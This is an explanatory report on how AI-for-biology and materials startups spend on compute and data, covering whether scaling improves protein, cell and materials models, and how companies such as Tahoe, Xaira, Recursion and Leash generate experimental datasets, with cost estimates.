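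Before training its largest model, Basecamp trained three pairs of smaller ones to compare its own DNA data with a public collection. By the six-operations rule, these six published experiments together took less than 2% as much computing as the final run. The share for all its experiments was probably higher, since companies seldom publish the ones that led nowhere.

Simulation is a separate expense for chemistry and materials companies, whose models learn from quantum-mechanical calculations. Hatem Helal founded Potential Sciences, a British startup that has rewritten these calculations to run on AI chips. In the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026), he claims that with code that is 100 times more efficient, a seed round can pay for calculations that once required a dedicated data center. Helal is promoting his own product, but his comparison suggests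 how much computing such data can require.

**Screening** can cost very little or a great deal, depending on the method. A language model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token. Scoring a million proteins of 300 amino acids each with a 40-billion-parameter model would take about 17 H100-hours at 40% utilization, or $50. Scoring a billion would cost $50,000. Simulating how each candidate moves takes far more computing, so companies have good reason to score candidates with a language model first and simulate only those that score well.

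**Reinforcement learning** lets a startup adapt someone else's large language model. The model attempts many problems in chemistry or biology, a program or an experiment scores the answers, and further training makes the better answers more likely. Generating the answers leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume that this work uses 5% to 20% of that capacity in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, so even specialists can only roughly estimate the cost. At 10%, each operation costs four times as much as in the $2.1 million example.

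### The clusters that companies have disclosed

Few startups say how many chips they use. Most of the figures below come from listed companies and nonprofits.

| Organization | Chips | Date | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion (BioHive-2) | 504 H100s | Completed May 2024 | Own supercomputer |
| Arc Institute (Evo 2) | over 2,000 H100s | Model released February 2025 | Short-term cloud access |
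| Basecamp Research (EDEN) | 1,008 Nvidia Hopper chips | Model released January 2026 | — |
| Eli Lilly (LillyPod) | 1,016 Blackwell Ultra chips | Early 2026 | Own supercomputer |
| Roche | over 3,500 Blackwell chips | March 2026 | Own machines and cloud |
| Biohub | 10,000 | Planned by 2028 | — |

Recursion (2024) called BioHive-2 the largest supercomputer in the pharmaceutical industry. At 40% utilization, it could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 57 days. Less than two years later, Roche had almost seven times as many chips, R&D World reported. The difference in computing power is even larger, because Roche's Blackwell chips are newer and faster than BioHive-2's H100s.

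Biohub describes its plan to reach about 10,000 chips as a tenfold expansion, so it had about 1,000 when it announced the plan. Renting 10,000 H100s around the clock for a year at $3 an hour each would cost $263 million, most of a $300 million round. A startup that wants a cluster of that size for several years would need to raise much more.

These counts measure capacity rather than use, and the owners do not devote all of that capacity to training models. Lilly planned to use its cluster for genome analysis and model training, but also for simulations of its factories, clinical trial paperwork and medical imaging, according to Buntz (2025), in *Lilly says it's building pharma's most powerful AI supercomputer with Nvidia*.

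There is little public evidence so far of what the clusters have produced. When Roche announced its expansion, R&D World noted that none of these drug companies had publicly linked a specific clinical candidate to its AI infrastructure. R&D World later reported that Lilly had described a model that helped design a promising small-molecule drug candidate by suggesting a new chemical fragment. It is early to expect more, because Lilly had eight GPUs for research computing when Thomas Fuchs, who leads its AI work, joined in 2024.

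### Computing as a form of investment

Some backers supply computing as well as money. The British government's Sovereign AI fund invested in an eight-figure round that Potential Sciences announced on November 5, 2026, and is also giving the company time on the AI Research Resource, a group of national supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. A million H100-hours would be worth $3 million to a company that would otherwise have rented them at $3 an hour, but much less to one that would rather spend the money on chemists.

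Nvidia often both invests in a startup and supplies its computing. Its venture arm, NVentures, invested in Basecamp after years of technical collaboration, and Basecamp trained its EDEN models with Nvidia's help, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), the startup's law firm. Nvidia is also providing the computing infrastructure for Basecamp's next project, a two-year effort to collect and analyze far more genes, according to pharmaphorum's *Basecamp lifts veil on Trillion Gene Atlas genomics push*. Nvidia has also helped organizations in which it holds no shares. It gave the scientists behind Evo 2 access to 2,000 H100s, which would have cost about $13 million to rent for three months at $3 per GPU per hour. In January 2026 it joined Lilly in building a $1 billion drug discovery laboratory, Kaylor reports.

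When a supplier invests in its customers, some of the spending can be circular. Suppose Nvidia invests $50 million in a startup that then spends $50 million on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gets its cash back as revenue and keeps the shares. The startup appears to have attracted a large investment and Nvidia appears to have made a large sale, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Investors who take these as signs of demand may overpay for both companies. If the startup fails, Nvidia loses both a customer and an investment.

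The case for such deals is that the startup needs the chips anyway and uses them. Other investors usually supply most of a round, so most of what the startup spends on chips is their money. Science startups are also too small to make much difference to Nvidia's sales. Biology and materials startups have raised about $4 billion a year for all purposes, while Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI alone spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024.

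The risk of inflated chip sales seems minor for science startups. Their valuations are a more serious concern, because Nvidia can accept a higher share price than an ordinary investor would if it expects to profit from selling chips to the startup. A startup may also find it hard to change suppliers later, because Nvidia sells software for biology along with its chips. This software includes tools for building AI agents, which Kerravala (2026) describes in *Nvidia bets on agentic AI to turbocharge biotech discovery*. Basecamp used Nvidia's libraries to train EDEN.

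### The gap between universities and companies

Few universities can pay for thousands of chips for months at a time. When the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2023), a philanthropy, announced a GPU cluster for biology, it said such systems were too expensive for many organizations, especially academic ones. Academics can work around this by finding partners. For example, Stanford researchers helped build Evo 2, and Stanford Engineering lists Arc Institute and Nvidia as the other major institutions involved.

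The gap matters mainly for the largest models. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 420 H100-hours at 40% utilization, which costs about $1,250. Most models in Epoch's survey have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and universities produced the vast majority of the publicly documented ones. Companies built a much larger share of the 72 models Epoch classes as notable, but that group includes frontier language models, which make the companies' lead look larger than it is in biology alone.

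Researchers can also start from a model that someone else paid to train. About one in five models in the survey were built this way, most often from Meta's ESM-2. Universities therefore benefit from corporate spending as long as companies keep releasing their models. Epoch thinks a lack of good data holds biology models back more than a lack of computing does. If so, many university groups would gain more from new measurements than from more chips.

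Governments are expanding public computing. In the United States, a November 2025 executive order set up the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Department of Energy to apply AI to science. Nvidia is helping to build the department's largest scientific supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory and is supporting seven new systems at Argonne and Los Alamos, according to *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026).

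The $1 billion in that title covers university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government, and Nvidia has not said how it will divide the money. It comes to $200 million a year, which would rent about 7,600 H100s around the clock at $3 an hour each if all of it went to universities. That is fewer chips than Biohub alone plans to have by 2028. Universities also have to share some public machines with companies, now that governments use computing time to support startups such as Potential Sciences.

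## Do bigger models and datasets predict better?

Bigger models and datasets often predict better, but each increase helps less than the one before. In biology, small models with the right data have repeatedly matched or beaten very large ones. This matters to investors because large funding rounds rest partly on the idea that a company can buy better predictions with more computing and data. The idea comes from language models, where researchers can forecast, before paying for a training run, how far the error will fall.

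### The formula behind the argument

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as parameters, data or training compute grow. DeepMind popularized this form in 2022 with a language model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. *A* and *B* set the size of the errors caused by too few parameters and too little data, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly those errors shrink. Researchers train many models of different sizes and choose the five constants that fit the results best.

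DeepMind's constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They give these predictions:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.16 | 0.54 | 2.39 |
| 100 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.07 | 0.54 | 2.30 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |

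The first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 0.19, while the second lowers it by only 0.09 and costs ten times as much. Adding parameters alone cannot bring the loss below 2.23, because the shortage of data contributes 0.54. The last two rows use the same amount of computing, but the smaller model has a much lower loss because it was trained on ten times as much text.

Some scaling laws omit a floor like *E*. In the formulas from the influential *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the loss falls toward zero as models and datasets grow. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) also omits the floor in its formula for proteins, L = A × C^(−α), where *C* is training compute. It uses six training runs for each way of dividing proteins into tokens, and *C* excludes the compute used to learn the tokens. A formula without a floor can fit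 the tested range well but predict too low a loss for a model a hundred times larger.

Lower loss also does not guarantee a more useful model. OpenAI trained a protein model, GPT-4b micro, for its work with Retro Biosciences, a startup that studies aging. Larger versions trained on more data improved predictably in loss and on standard protein tests, according to OpenAI's article *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*. That let the developers experiment at small scale before training the final model. But the same article calls computer tests of protein models "often of limited value", because it is unclear whether better scores carry over to the laboratory.

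### Protein models: the evidence for scale

*A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) argues for larger training runs. It reports that the loss of protein models closely follows a power law and that Meta's ESM models improved as they grew. It also describes protein models as undertrained even after far more training than a language model of the same size would need.

The best-known attempt to scale up is ESM3, which the startup EvolutionaryScale introduced in 2024. The company trained it on 3.15 billion protein sequences (Губайловский, *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками и уже бросили вызов*) and built versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to design a protein that would hold a few atoms in specified positions. After extra training on this kind of problem, the three versions solved about 19%, 37% and 66% of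 the prompts. This is strong evidence that model size helped with a difficult design task, although the answers were judged by computer.

ESM3 also produced a new fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative. Laboratory tests confirmed that it glows, but this is weak evidence that larger models work better, because EvolutionaryScale used the 7-billion-parameter version rather than the largest one and did not run the same search with a much smaller model.

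### Protein models: the evidence against

Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, found diminishing returns and a plateau in the loss. They trained a model with 35 million parameters, using each sequence only once. Its perplexity was comparable to that of ESM-2 (15 billion parameters) and xTrimoPGLM (100 billion). Perplexity is another way to express the loss. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among 10 equally likely amino acids. Guessing at random among all 20 gives a perplexity of 20.

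Protein models can be undertrained and also stuck on a plateau, probably because they were running out of new sequences while they still had more to learn. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues at BioMap and Tsinghua University trained more than 300 protein models and found that repeating a standard database brought diminishing returns in some and overfitting in others, meaning that they memorized their examples and got worse at predicting new ones. Adding proteins from metagenomics, the sequencing of DNA from whole communities of microbes, helped to avoid both problems. A model learns much less from its tenth reading of a protein than from its first, so repeating the data did not usefully increase *D* in the scaling formula.

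Scaling has helped even less with predicting the effects of mutations. ProteinGym, a widely used benchmark, gathers laboratory measurements of more than two million protein variants and checks whether a model ranks them in the right order. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. ESM-2's score rises with model size to about 0.41 at 650 million parameters, then slips to about 0.40 at 15 billion. This may be because the largest version assigns such a high probability to the natural sequence that it rates almost any change as bad, which makes it worse at telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

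A drug or enzyme company choosing mutations would therefore gain nothing from paying for the largest ESM-2. It might still want a large model to design new proteins, as the ESM3 results suggest.

### How related sequences can replace parameters

MSA Pairformer beat earlier leading models on ProteinGym with 111 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the largest ESM-2 model. It can be small because it takes a multiple sequence alignment as input along with the protein.

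To make an alignment, software searches a database for relatives of the protein and stacks them in rows, so that each column holds the amino acids at the same position in different species. If a column contains leucine in nearly every species, a mutation there is probably harmful, whereas a position with many different amino acids can probably tolerate change. If two columns usually change together, the two positions may touch in the folded protein.

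A model given only one sequence has to store such patterns in its parameters for every protein family, while a model given an alignment can look them up there and use its parameters to learn how to read alignments in general. MSA Pairformer also gives more weight to the related sequences most informative about the protein in question. It beat the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 by about six percentage points at predicting which positions touch.

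The same approach works for DNA. GPN-Star, which has 200 million parameters, uses whole-genome alignments across species and accounts for how closely they are related. It predicted the effects of genetic variants better than Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters. Evo 2 can also write new DNA, so this comparison covers only part of what it does.

Some companies use this advantage to sell their models. In *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning*, OpenProtein.AI advertises "trillion-parameter performance" from PoET-2, its protein model with 182 million parameters, at a fraction of the computing. The phrase is marketing, because nobody has trained a comparable protein model with a trillion parameters, but the results for MSA Pairformer and GPN-Star make it believable that a small model can match much larger ones.

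Alignments still require data, since somebody has to sequence the related proteins. They also help little with proteins that have few known relatives or were designed by computer. Searching for relatives takes time, which adds up for a company that wants to score a billion candidates.

### Cells: large models against simple arithmetic

The evidence for scale is weakest for models of cell response. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five were foundation models trained on the gene activity of millions of cells. None of the seven outperformed the simple baselines they were compared with.

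One test used cells in which researchers had switched up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted gene activity for the other half. The competing method just added the two single effects:

activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − activity in untreated cells

Adding the separate effects of two genetic changes predicted their combined effect with substantially smaller errors than every deep learning model, even though this method used no data on pairs. Adding is a sensible guess because most genes respond additively, but biologists are often most interested in the exceptions, where the combined effect differs from the sum. The data contained 5,035 of these exceptions out of a possible 124,000. No deep learning model identified them better than a method that predicted no change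 from untreated cells.

In another test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was never changed in their training data. The baselines were the average response across the training data and a linear model. The linear model describes each gene and each change with ten numbers, learns how to combine the two lists, and adds the average response. None of the deep learning models consistently beat either baseline.

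Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried to test the models fairly. They asked the models' developers to review their code, and when one team's correction made its model's results worse, they reported the better original results. But they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and limited additional training to three days. A larger model might do better on healthy tissue, which behaves differently.

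Other groups have reached similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025), Wong, Hill and Moccia of Pfizer beat the leading deep learning methods with a simple baseline. Pfizer is a potential customer for these models and has no obvious reason to play them down. *Systema* compared three methods with simple averages on ten datasets covering five cell types, and the averages did about as well. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* extends the result to a related problem, predicting how one group of cells will respond to a stimulus from the responses of other groups. A method without a neural network matched or beat the deep models on four datasets.

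Adding more cells has not solved the problem so far. DenAdel and colleagues pretrained hundreds of models on samples of different sizes from a collection of 22.2 million cells. Performance usually stopped improving once the sample reached a small fraction of the collection. Later datasets hold more than 100 million cells, but there is little reason to expect a different result if they contain more of the same kind of measurement.

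### Are the tests unfair to large models?

Defenders of deep learning say that some of these comparisons use the wrong measure. Suppose a perturbation changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each, and measurement noise adds a typical error of 0.3 to every gene. A perfect prediction then has a total squared error of 90 (1,000 × 0.3²), and a prediction of no change is only slightly worse, at 110. A model that identifies all 20 genes but adds a random error of 0.15 to each of its 1,000 predictions has an error of about 112. It scores worse than predicting no change, even though a biologist would much rather have the list of 20 genes.

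Miller and colleagues at the British startup Shift Bioscience made a similar argument in 2025. They calibrated their measures so that an uninformative prediction scores badly and a repeat of the experiment scores well, and deep learning models then beat the simple baselines. Shift Bioscience develops such models and has an interest in this conclusion, but the measurement problem is real.

The choice of measure probably does not fully explain these results. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also scored the models on the genes that changed most, and on how well predicted changes correlated with real ones, and got the same overall result. The search for surprising pairs did not depend on average error either. *Systema*'s full title names another problem, systematic variation. Many perturbations stress a cell in similar ways, so a model can score well by learning what a stressed cell looks like without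 learning what each gene does. Correcting for this would lower the scores of some deep learning models as well as those of the averages.

*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, notes that several newer benchmarks have found measures on which foundation models do better. Its view is that "the jury is still out," and it recommends choosing measures that suit the intended use. A drug company, for example, might count how many of a model's top 50 suggestions work in the laboratory. A startup that wants to sell a virtual cell should be able to provide that count, which can't be read from a score averaged over thousands of genes.

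*In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes one of the more promising models, which learns directly from perturbation experiments, including drug treatments, and outperforms several earlier methods. However, the simplest method in that comparison predicts no change, and predicting the average response has usually been harder to beat.

### Materials: more calculations have helped

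Materials models provide better evidence for investors who want to pay for data. Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark, tests how well models find the stable crystals among more than 200,000 hypothetical ones. A crystal is stable if separating into other materials would not lower its energy. The main score, F1, combines the share of a model's "stable" predictions that are right with the share of the stable crystals that it finds, and a perfect model scores 1.

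| Model | Structures in the training data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 | about 1.6 million | 0.669 |
| eSEN, small dataset | about 1.6 million | 0.831 |
| eSEN, large dataset | over 100 million | 0.925 |

Meta's two eSEN models share a design and have 30 million parameters each, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the effect of training data. Increasing the training set from 1.6 million structures to more than 100 million cut the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half, from 0.169 to 0.075. Many of the new structures showed atoms pushed away from their resting positions, so the improvement may not be due to quantity alone.

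The change from MACE-MP-0 to the first eSEN brought a larger gain with no new data. eSEN has several times as many parameters and a better design, and we can't tell from the table how much each contributed. Still, a startup can train a model of eSEN's size without a huge cluster.

A model with a high F1 score can still do badly at other tasks. Meta's earlier eqV2 scored about 0.92 but was very bad at predicting how well crystals conduct heat. It predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy, which makes it faster but can introduce small inconsistencies. These matter for heat conduction because it depends on tiny differences in force. The benchmark's developers have since added heat conduction to the ranking.

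Matbench Discovery leaves out most of what happens after a company has a list of candidate crystals, including whether a chemist can make them, whether they survive heat and moisture, and whether they do anything useful. It uses density functional theory (DFT) calculations at absolute zero to label crystals as stable, so a model that copied every error in DFT would get a perfect score. Its test crystals mostly come from swapping elements in known structures, which makes it a weak test of entirely new structures. An improvement from 0.83 to 0.93 should save a startup some wasted calculations, but it doesn't show how many more useful materials the startup will find.

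### General-purpose models as competitors

The largest models are general-purpose. If they can match models specialized in science, a startup that sells protein models could lose its market to a company that spends far more on computing.

In OpenAI's protein experiments of November 2026, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to bind five targets. Specialized models then chose the amino acids and picked the candidates for testing. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original 2023 paper. OpenAI points out that success rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter the designs and what they count as binding, so the gap may not reflect the quality of the designs.

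GPT-6.2 did better when it started from proteins that already worked. It rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned antibody fragments, 179 (66%) still bound. Redesigning a working protein is easier than designing a binder from scratch, but it is close to what many drug companies pay for. On a computer test of shape design, 43.7% of designs from a newer internal OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

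Anthropic instead had Claude run publicly available specialist models, choose among their outputs and decide what to try next in the campaign that produced binders for 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound, or 27%, compared with the 10% to 15% it considers typical. Claude's success rate on one target was 40%, versus 3.7% for entrants in an earlier public competition. None of its 90 designs for another target, maltose-binding protein, was confirmed to bind.

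Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that the advance is coordinating the specialist tools through ordinary language. Claude also had a prompt of about 30,000 tokens that explained how to run a design campaign, so some of the expertise came from people. Horsman estimates that the laboratory tests cost more than $100,000. The largest computing allowance for a single session, 12,500 H100-hours, would cost about $37,500 at $3 an hour, so the tests probably cost more than the computing.

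The latest Claude models have also learned a great deal about protein sequences. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when the same proteins had their letters shuffled. This 45-point difference measures how much it has learned about real sequences. On the same measure, the best open protein language model tested, ProGen3 with 3 billion parameters, scored 33 points. ProtGPT3 scored 28 with 10 billion parameters and 12 with 1.3 billion, so size helped within that family, but the smaller ProGen3 still outscored the larger ProtGPT3.

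This test favors models that read from left to right. ESM-2 scored only 7 points on it, but nearly 35 when given the amino acids on both sides of the gap, as it is in normal use. GPT-6.2 scored close to zero, although it had designed working binders. A general-purpose model can evidently design useful proteins without being good at predicting natural sequences.

In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang doubts that these models understand how proteins fold and thinks they rely mostly on recall of biological data from training. Recall may be good enough for a customer whose protein resembles known ones. It would help less with an unfamiliar protein, where a startup's own measurements should be most useful.

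### What this means for companies that sell specialized models

凤凰网科技 suggests that a drug company could buy a GPT-6 subscription and stop paying separately for protein design tools. This is a real threat, but more so for some companies than others. The tools that Claude ran are free, so a subscription mainly replaces the people or software that operate them. A startup that sells a convenient interface to open models has little protection. Cradle and similar companies also offer experience from customers' projects and data from their own laboratories, which a general model does not automatically have.

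Startups that develop their own drugs may benefit. They can use Claude or GPT-6 like any other tool, and cheaper design leaves more money for testing. But their investors should worry more about competition, because a good design model is less of an advantage when every rival can rent one.

Safety rules give specialized companies some protection for now. In August 2026 Anthropic withheld protein design from general users of Claude Fable 5 because the same skills could help someone make a biological weapon. It planned to give approved scientists access, so the protection may not last long for companies that sell to established laboratories.

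### Where more data, better data and more compute help

More data help most when they cover something new. In Tu's test, both Claude and the protein language models did better on larger protein families, which suggests that sequencing more members of a small family would improve predictions for it. But researchers do not always collect data where they would help most. Mohnen and other economists found that after AlphaFold2 appeared, more of the protein structures that laboratories published showed known proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, and fewer came from new protein families. A database can grow quickly this way without improving predictions for the proteins it doesn't cover.

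Better data matter most for models of cells. In Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' test of unseen genes, only a linear model trained on perturbation experiments in a different cell type consistently performed best. Pretraining on unperturbed cells was only slightly better than using random numbers. A startup that pays for a few million well-chosen perturbation measurements may therefore gain more than one that adds 100 million unperturbed cells to its training set. The linear model predicted best for genes that behaved similarly in the two cell types, so even good perturbation data may not transfer to very different tissue.

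**More training compute** helps when there is enough varied data to train on, as ESM3's design results suggest. More compute can also help after training. When Claude's Mythos Preview worked on all its targets in one 48-hour session, with up to 12,500 H100-hours, 26.7% of its designs bound. When it worked on one target at a time, with up to 2,500 H100-hours for each, the rate rose to 35.1%. The separate sessions also allowed more time per target and included two additional targets, so the extra compute may explain only part of the gain. A startup can afford to test this itself, since 2,500 H100-hours cost about $7,500.

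## How do biology startups make their own data?

Biology startups make data by running the same kind of experiment thousands or millions of times and recording every result in one format. They do this because public collections leave out much of what they need. Nearly 63% of AI models for biology were trained on two public databases of protein sequences and structures, according to Bessemer Venture Partners' *Building biology-native data infrastructure for the AI era* (2026). Bessemer, which invests in companies that fill gaps in public data, finds no comparable collection of data on how cells respond to drugs or altered genes.

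### Sequencing single cells

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, so counting the RNA from each gene shows which genes the cell is using. Single-cell sequencing counts the RNA in each cell separately. A company can then compare treated cells with untreated ones.

Tahoe Therapeutics, a startup in South San Francisco, used this method to build Tahoe-100M, which it released in 2025. Parse Biosciences' *Scaling Single Cell Discovery to 100 Million Cells* describes the steps. The team mixed 50 cancer cell lines in equal proportions and grew the mixture in a gel on 14 plates, each with 96 small wells. Nearly every well received one drug at one of three doses, while two control wells per plate received only the solvent. After 24 hours, the team separated the cells and treated them with a chemical to preserve their RNA.

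The laboratory then had to track which RNA came from which cell. It added short DNA barcodes in several rounds, starting with one that identified the well, and mixed the cells between rounds so that almost every cell ended up with its own combination of barcodes. Sequencing machines read about 10,000 RNA fragments per cell. Software sorted the fragments by barcode and used inherited genetic differences to identify which of the 50 lines each cell belonged to. The final dataset covered 100.6 million cells from 56,829 combinations of drug, dose and cell line, an average of about 1,770 cells per combination.

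Xaira, the drug developer that raised over $1 billion in 2024, makes genes less active instead of adding drugs. It gives each cell a guide, a short piece of RNA that directs a protein to the gene being targeted. Sequencing then shows which guide the cell received and how its other genes responded. Xaira's X-Atlas/Orion dataset, released in June 2025, covers 8 million cells in two screens of nearly every human gene. Handling so many live cells takes hours and stresses them, which changes the RNA that the experiment measures. Xaira therefore preserves the cells chemically and freezes them first, its vice president Ci Chu explains in the interview *How Xaira aims to fuel biology's 'ImageNet moment'* (Buntz, 2025).

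Xaira Therapeutics' *Dataset* describes the successor, X-Atlas/Pisces, which contains 25.6 million cells from seven screens. The guides' median reduction in the target gene's activity ranged from 48% in kidney cells to 96% in stem cells that were turning into other cell types. A model that treats every target gene as switched off will therefore learn from many cells in which the gene was still half active. Xaira found that cells with more of the guide usually have less of the target gene's RNA, so it can use the amount of guide to estimate how much the gene's activity fell.

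Single-cell sequencing doesn't measure proteins, which carry out most of a cell's functions. It also destroys the cell, so researchers can't track the same cell over time. 10,000 fragments are too few to detect many weakly active genes. Cancer cells in a gel may not respond as a patient's tissue would.

### Photographing cells

Recursion, the publicly traded company that built BioHive-2, makes data by photographing cells. Its robots put cells into wells, change a gene or add a compound, and apply fluorescent dyes that color parts of the cell such as the nucleus and the mitochondria. An automated microscope photographs every well. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and wells with similar lists contain cells that look alike. If a drug makes cells look like cells that lack a certain gene, the drug may act on the same process as that gene.

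One of Recursion's public datasets, RxRx3, contains 2.2 million images of cells from the lining of blood vessels. They cover 17,063 disabled genes and 1,674 compounds. Recursion keeps many more images private.

Taking pictures of cells is cheaper than sequencing because it needs no barcodes or RNA readings, and the pictures show changes in shape that RNA counts miss. However, they don't identify the molecules behind a change. Two drugs can make cells look alike for different reasons, and a drug will seem inactive if the dyes don't show its effects.

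### Screening DNA-tagged chemicals

Leash Biosciences, a startup in Salt Lake City, measures which small molecules stick to which proteins. It uses chemical libraries in which every molecule carries a DNA tag.

To build a DNA-encoded library, chemists attach a building block to one end of a DNA strand and a tag for that block to the other. They mix the products, split them into new tubes, and add another block and another tag. After three rounds, the DNA attached to each molecule records how that molecule was made. With 185 possible blocks in each round, the method gives 185³, or about 6.3 million, different molecules.

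The laboratory then puts the whole library into a tube with one protein fixed to tiny beads. It washes away whatever does not stick and sequences the remaining tags. If a tag appears far more often than in a control tube without the protein, its molecule probably binds to the protein.

Leash had 17 billion measurements in April 2024 (Utah Business, 2024). By November 2026 it had more than 44 billion, from 6.3 million molecules and nearly 1,000 proteins, according to *Leash Biosciences Raises $11M to Expand Automated Lab for AI Drug Discovery* (Pennic, 2026).

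A tag count is only a rough guide to how tightly a molecule binds, because the count also depends on how much of the molecule the chemists made. Some reactions fail, which leaves a tag attached to the wrong molecule. The DNA can interfere with binding, and a protein on a bead may not have its natural shape. Even a molecule that binds may have no effect on the protein's function or may never get into a cell.

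### Testing designed proteins and antibodies

Companies that design proteins need to know how tightly each design holds its target. Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss company, makes and tests designs for customers. It orders DNA that encodes each design, produces the protein, and passes it over a sensor coated with the target. The sensor's signal rises as the protein attaches and falls as it comes off. The two rates give the dissociation constant:

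K_D = k_off / k_on

A smaller K_D means tighter binding. If a protein attaches at 10⁵ per molar per second and comes off at 10⁻³ per second, K_D is 10⁻⁸ molar, or 10 nanomolar, which is binding tight enough to interest a drug company.

This gives far more detail about each molecule than a tag count does, but covers far fewer molecules. In a public contest in 2024, Adaptyv tested 400 designs against EGFR, a receptor involved in several cancers. It managed to produce 378 of them, and 53 of those bound to EGFR.

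A binding test doesn't measure most of the properties that a binder needs to become a drug. Bessemer says there are no large public datasets for properties such as solubility, stability at high temperature, clumping, binding to the wrong targets and immune reactions. A company that trains its model only on binding data may get better at designing molecules that bind tightly but later fail for one of these reasons.

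### What a dataset costs

In June 2025 the equipment maker 10x Genomics said that its largest kits brought reagents below one cent per cell, according to Buntz (2025), in *10x CTO on Chan Zuckerberg, Arc Institute ties and industrializing single-cell biology*. Sequencing costs extra. UMN Genomics Center's *Preferred Ultima UG 100 Pricing for 10x Genomics Projects* lists a price of $2,712 for 10 to 12 billion reads for customers outside the university. At these prices, a dataset with as many cells as Tahoe-100M and 10,000 reads per cell would cost:

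- reagents: 100 million cells × $0.01 = $1 million
- sequencing: 1 trillion reads ÷ 10 billion × $2,712 = about $270,000

The total is about $1.27 million, or $22 for each of Tahoe-100M's 56,829 combinations. Ten times as many cells would cost about $12.7 million, because both prices rise in proportion to the number of cells. Tahoe Therapeutics announced that it had raised $30 million to produce a billion cells, so materials alone could use more than 40% of the money. The estimate leaves out drugs, cell culture, staff, robots and wasted cells. Parse started with about 150 million cells to end up with 100 million.

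Binding tests cost much more per reading than Tahoe's cell measurements. Horsman estimates that Anthropic's protein campaign cost more than $100,000 for 1,440 designs, or roughly $70 or more per design. But each binding test gives a result for a different protein, while Tahoe typically uses readings from 1,770 cells to get a result for one combination.

Pooling lowers the price because samples can share reagents and labor once each has its own barcode. UCSF Genomics CoLab's *Pricing Overview* gives these prices for one type of single-cell test, with reagents:

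| How the laboratory processes the samples | Price per sample |
|---|---|
| One sample alone | $3,653 |
| 384 samples in one batch, each in its own reaction | about $770 |
| 384 samples pooled in four reactions | $169 |

The saving depends on filling the kit. With 198 samples in the 384-sample kit, the price rises to $327 each.

Tahoe also pools cell lines earlier, before it adds the drug. With 50 cell lines in every well, it needed 1,316 treated wells instead of 65,800. The trade site LabCritics puts the saving from Tahoe's method at up to 100-fold. But anything that goes wrong in a well affects all 50 lines.

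### Why a billion measurements may hold far fewer facts

Suppose a drug has no effect on a gene. A laboratory measures the gene's activity in untreated cells on Monday and gets an average reading of 100. On Tuesday it measures treated cells, but a slightly warmer incubator raises the average to 110, so the drug seems to increase the gene's activity by 10%. This false increase is a **batch effect**, a difference that comes from how or when people ran the experiment. Measuring a million more of Tuesday's cells would make the average more precise but would not remove the error.

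**Noise** is the random variation between individual readings, and it does average out. If *w* is the number of wells and *n* the number of cells in each, the typical error of the average is:

error = √(W²/w + C²/(w × n))

*W* is the typical difference between wells and *C* the typical difference between cells. With W = 10 and C = 100, the errors are:

| Wells | Cells per well | Total cells | Typical error |
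|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.3 |

Measuring ten times as many cells from the same well hardly reduces the error, but spreading the same number of cells over ten wells cuts it by more than two-thirds.
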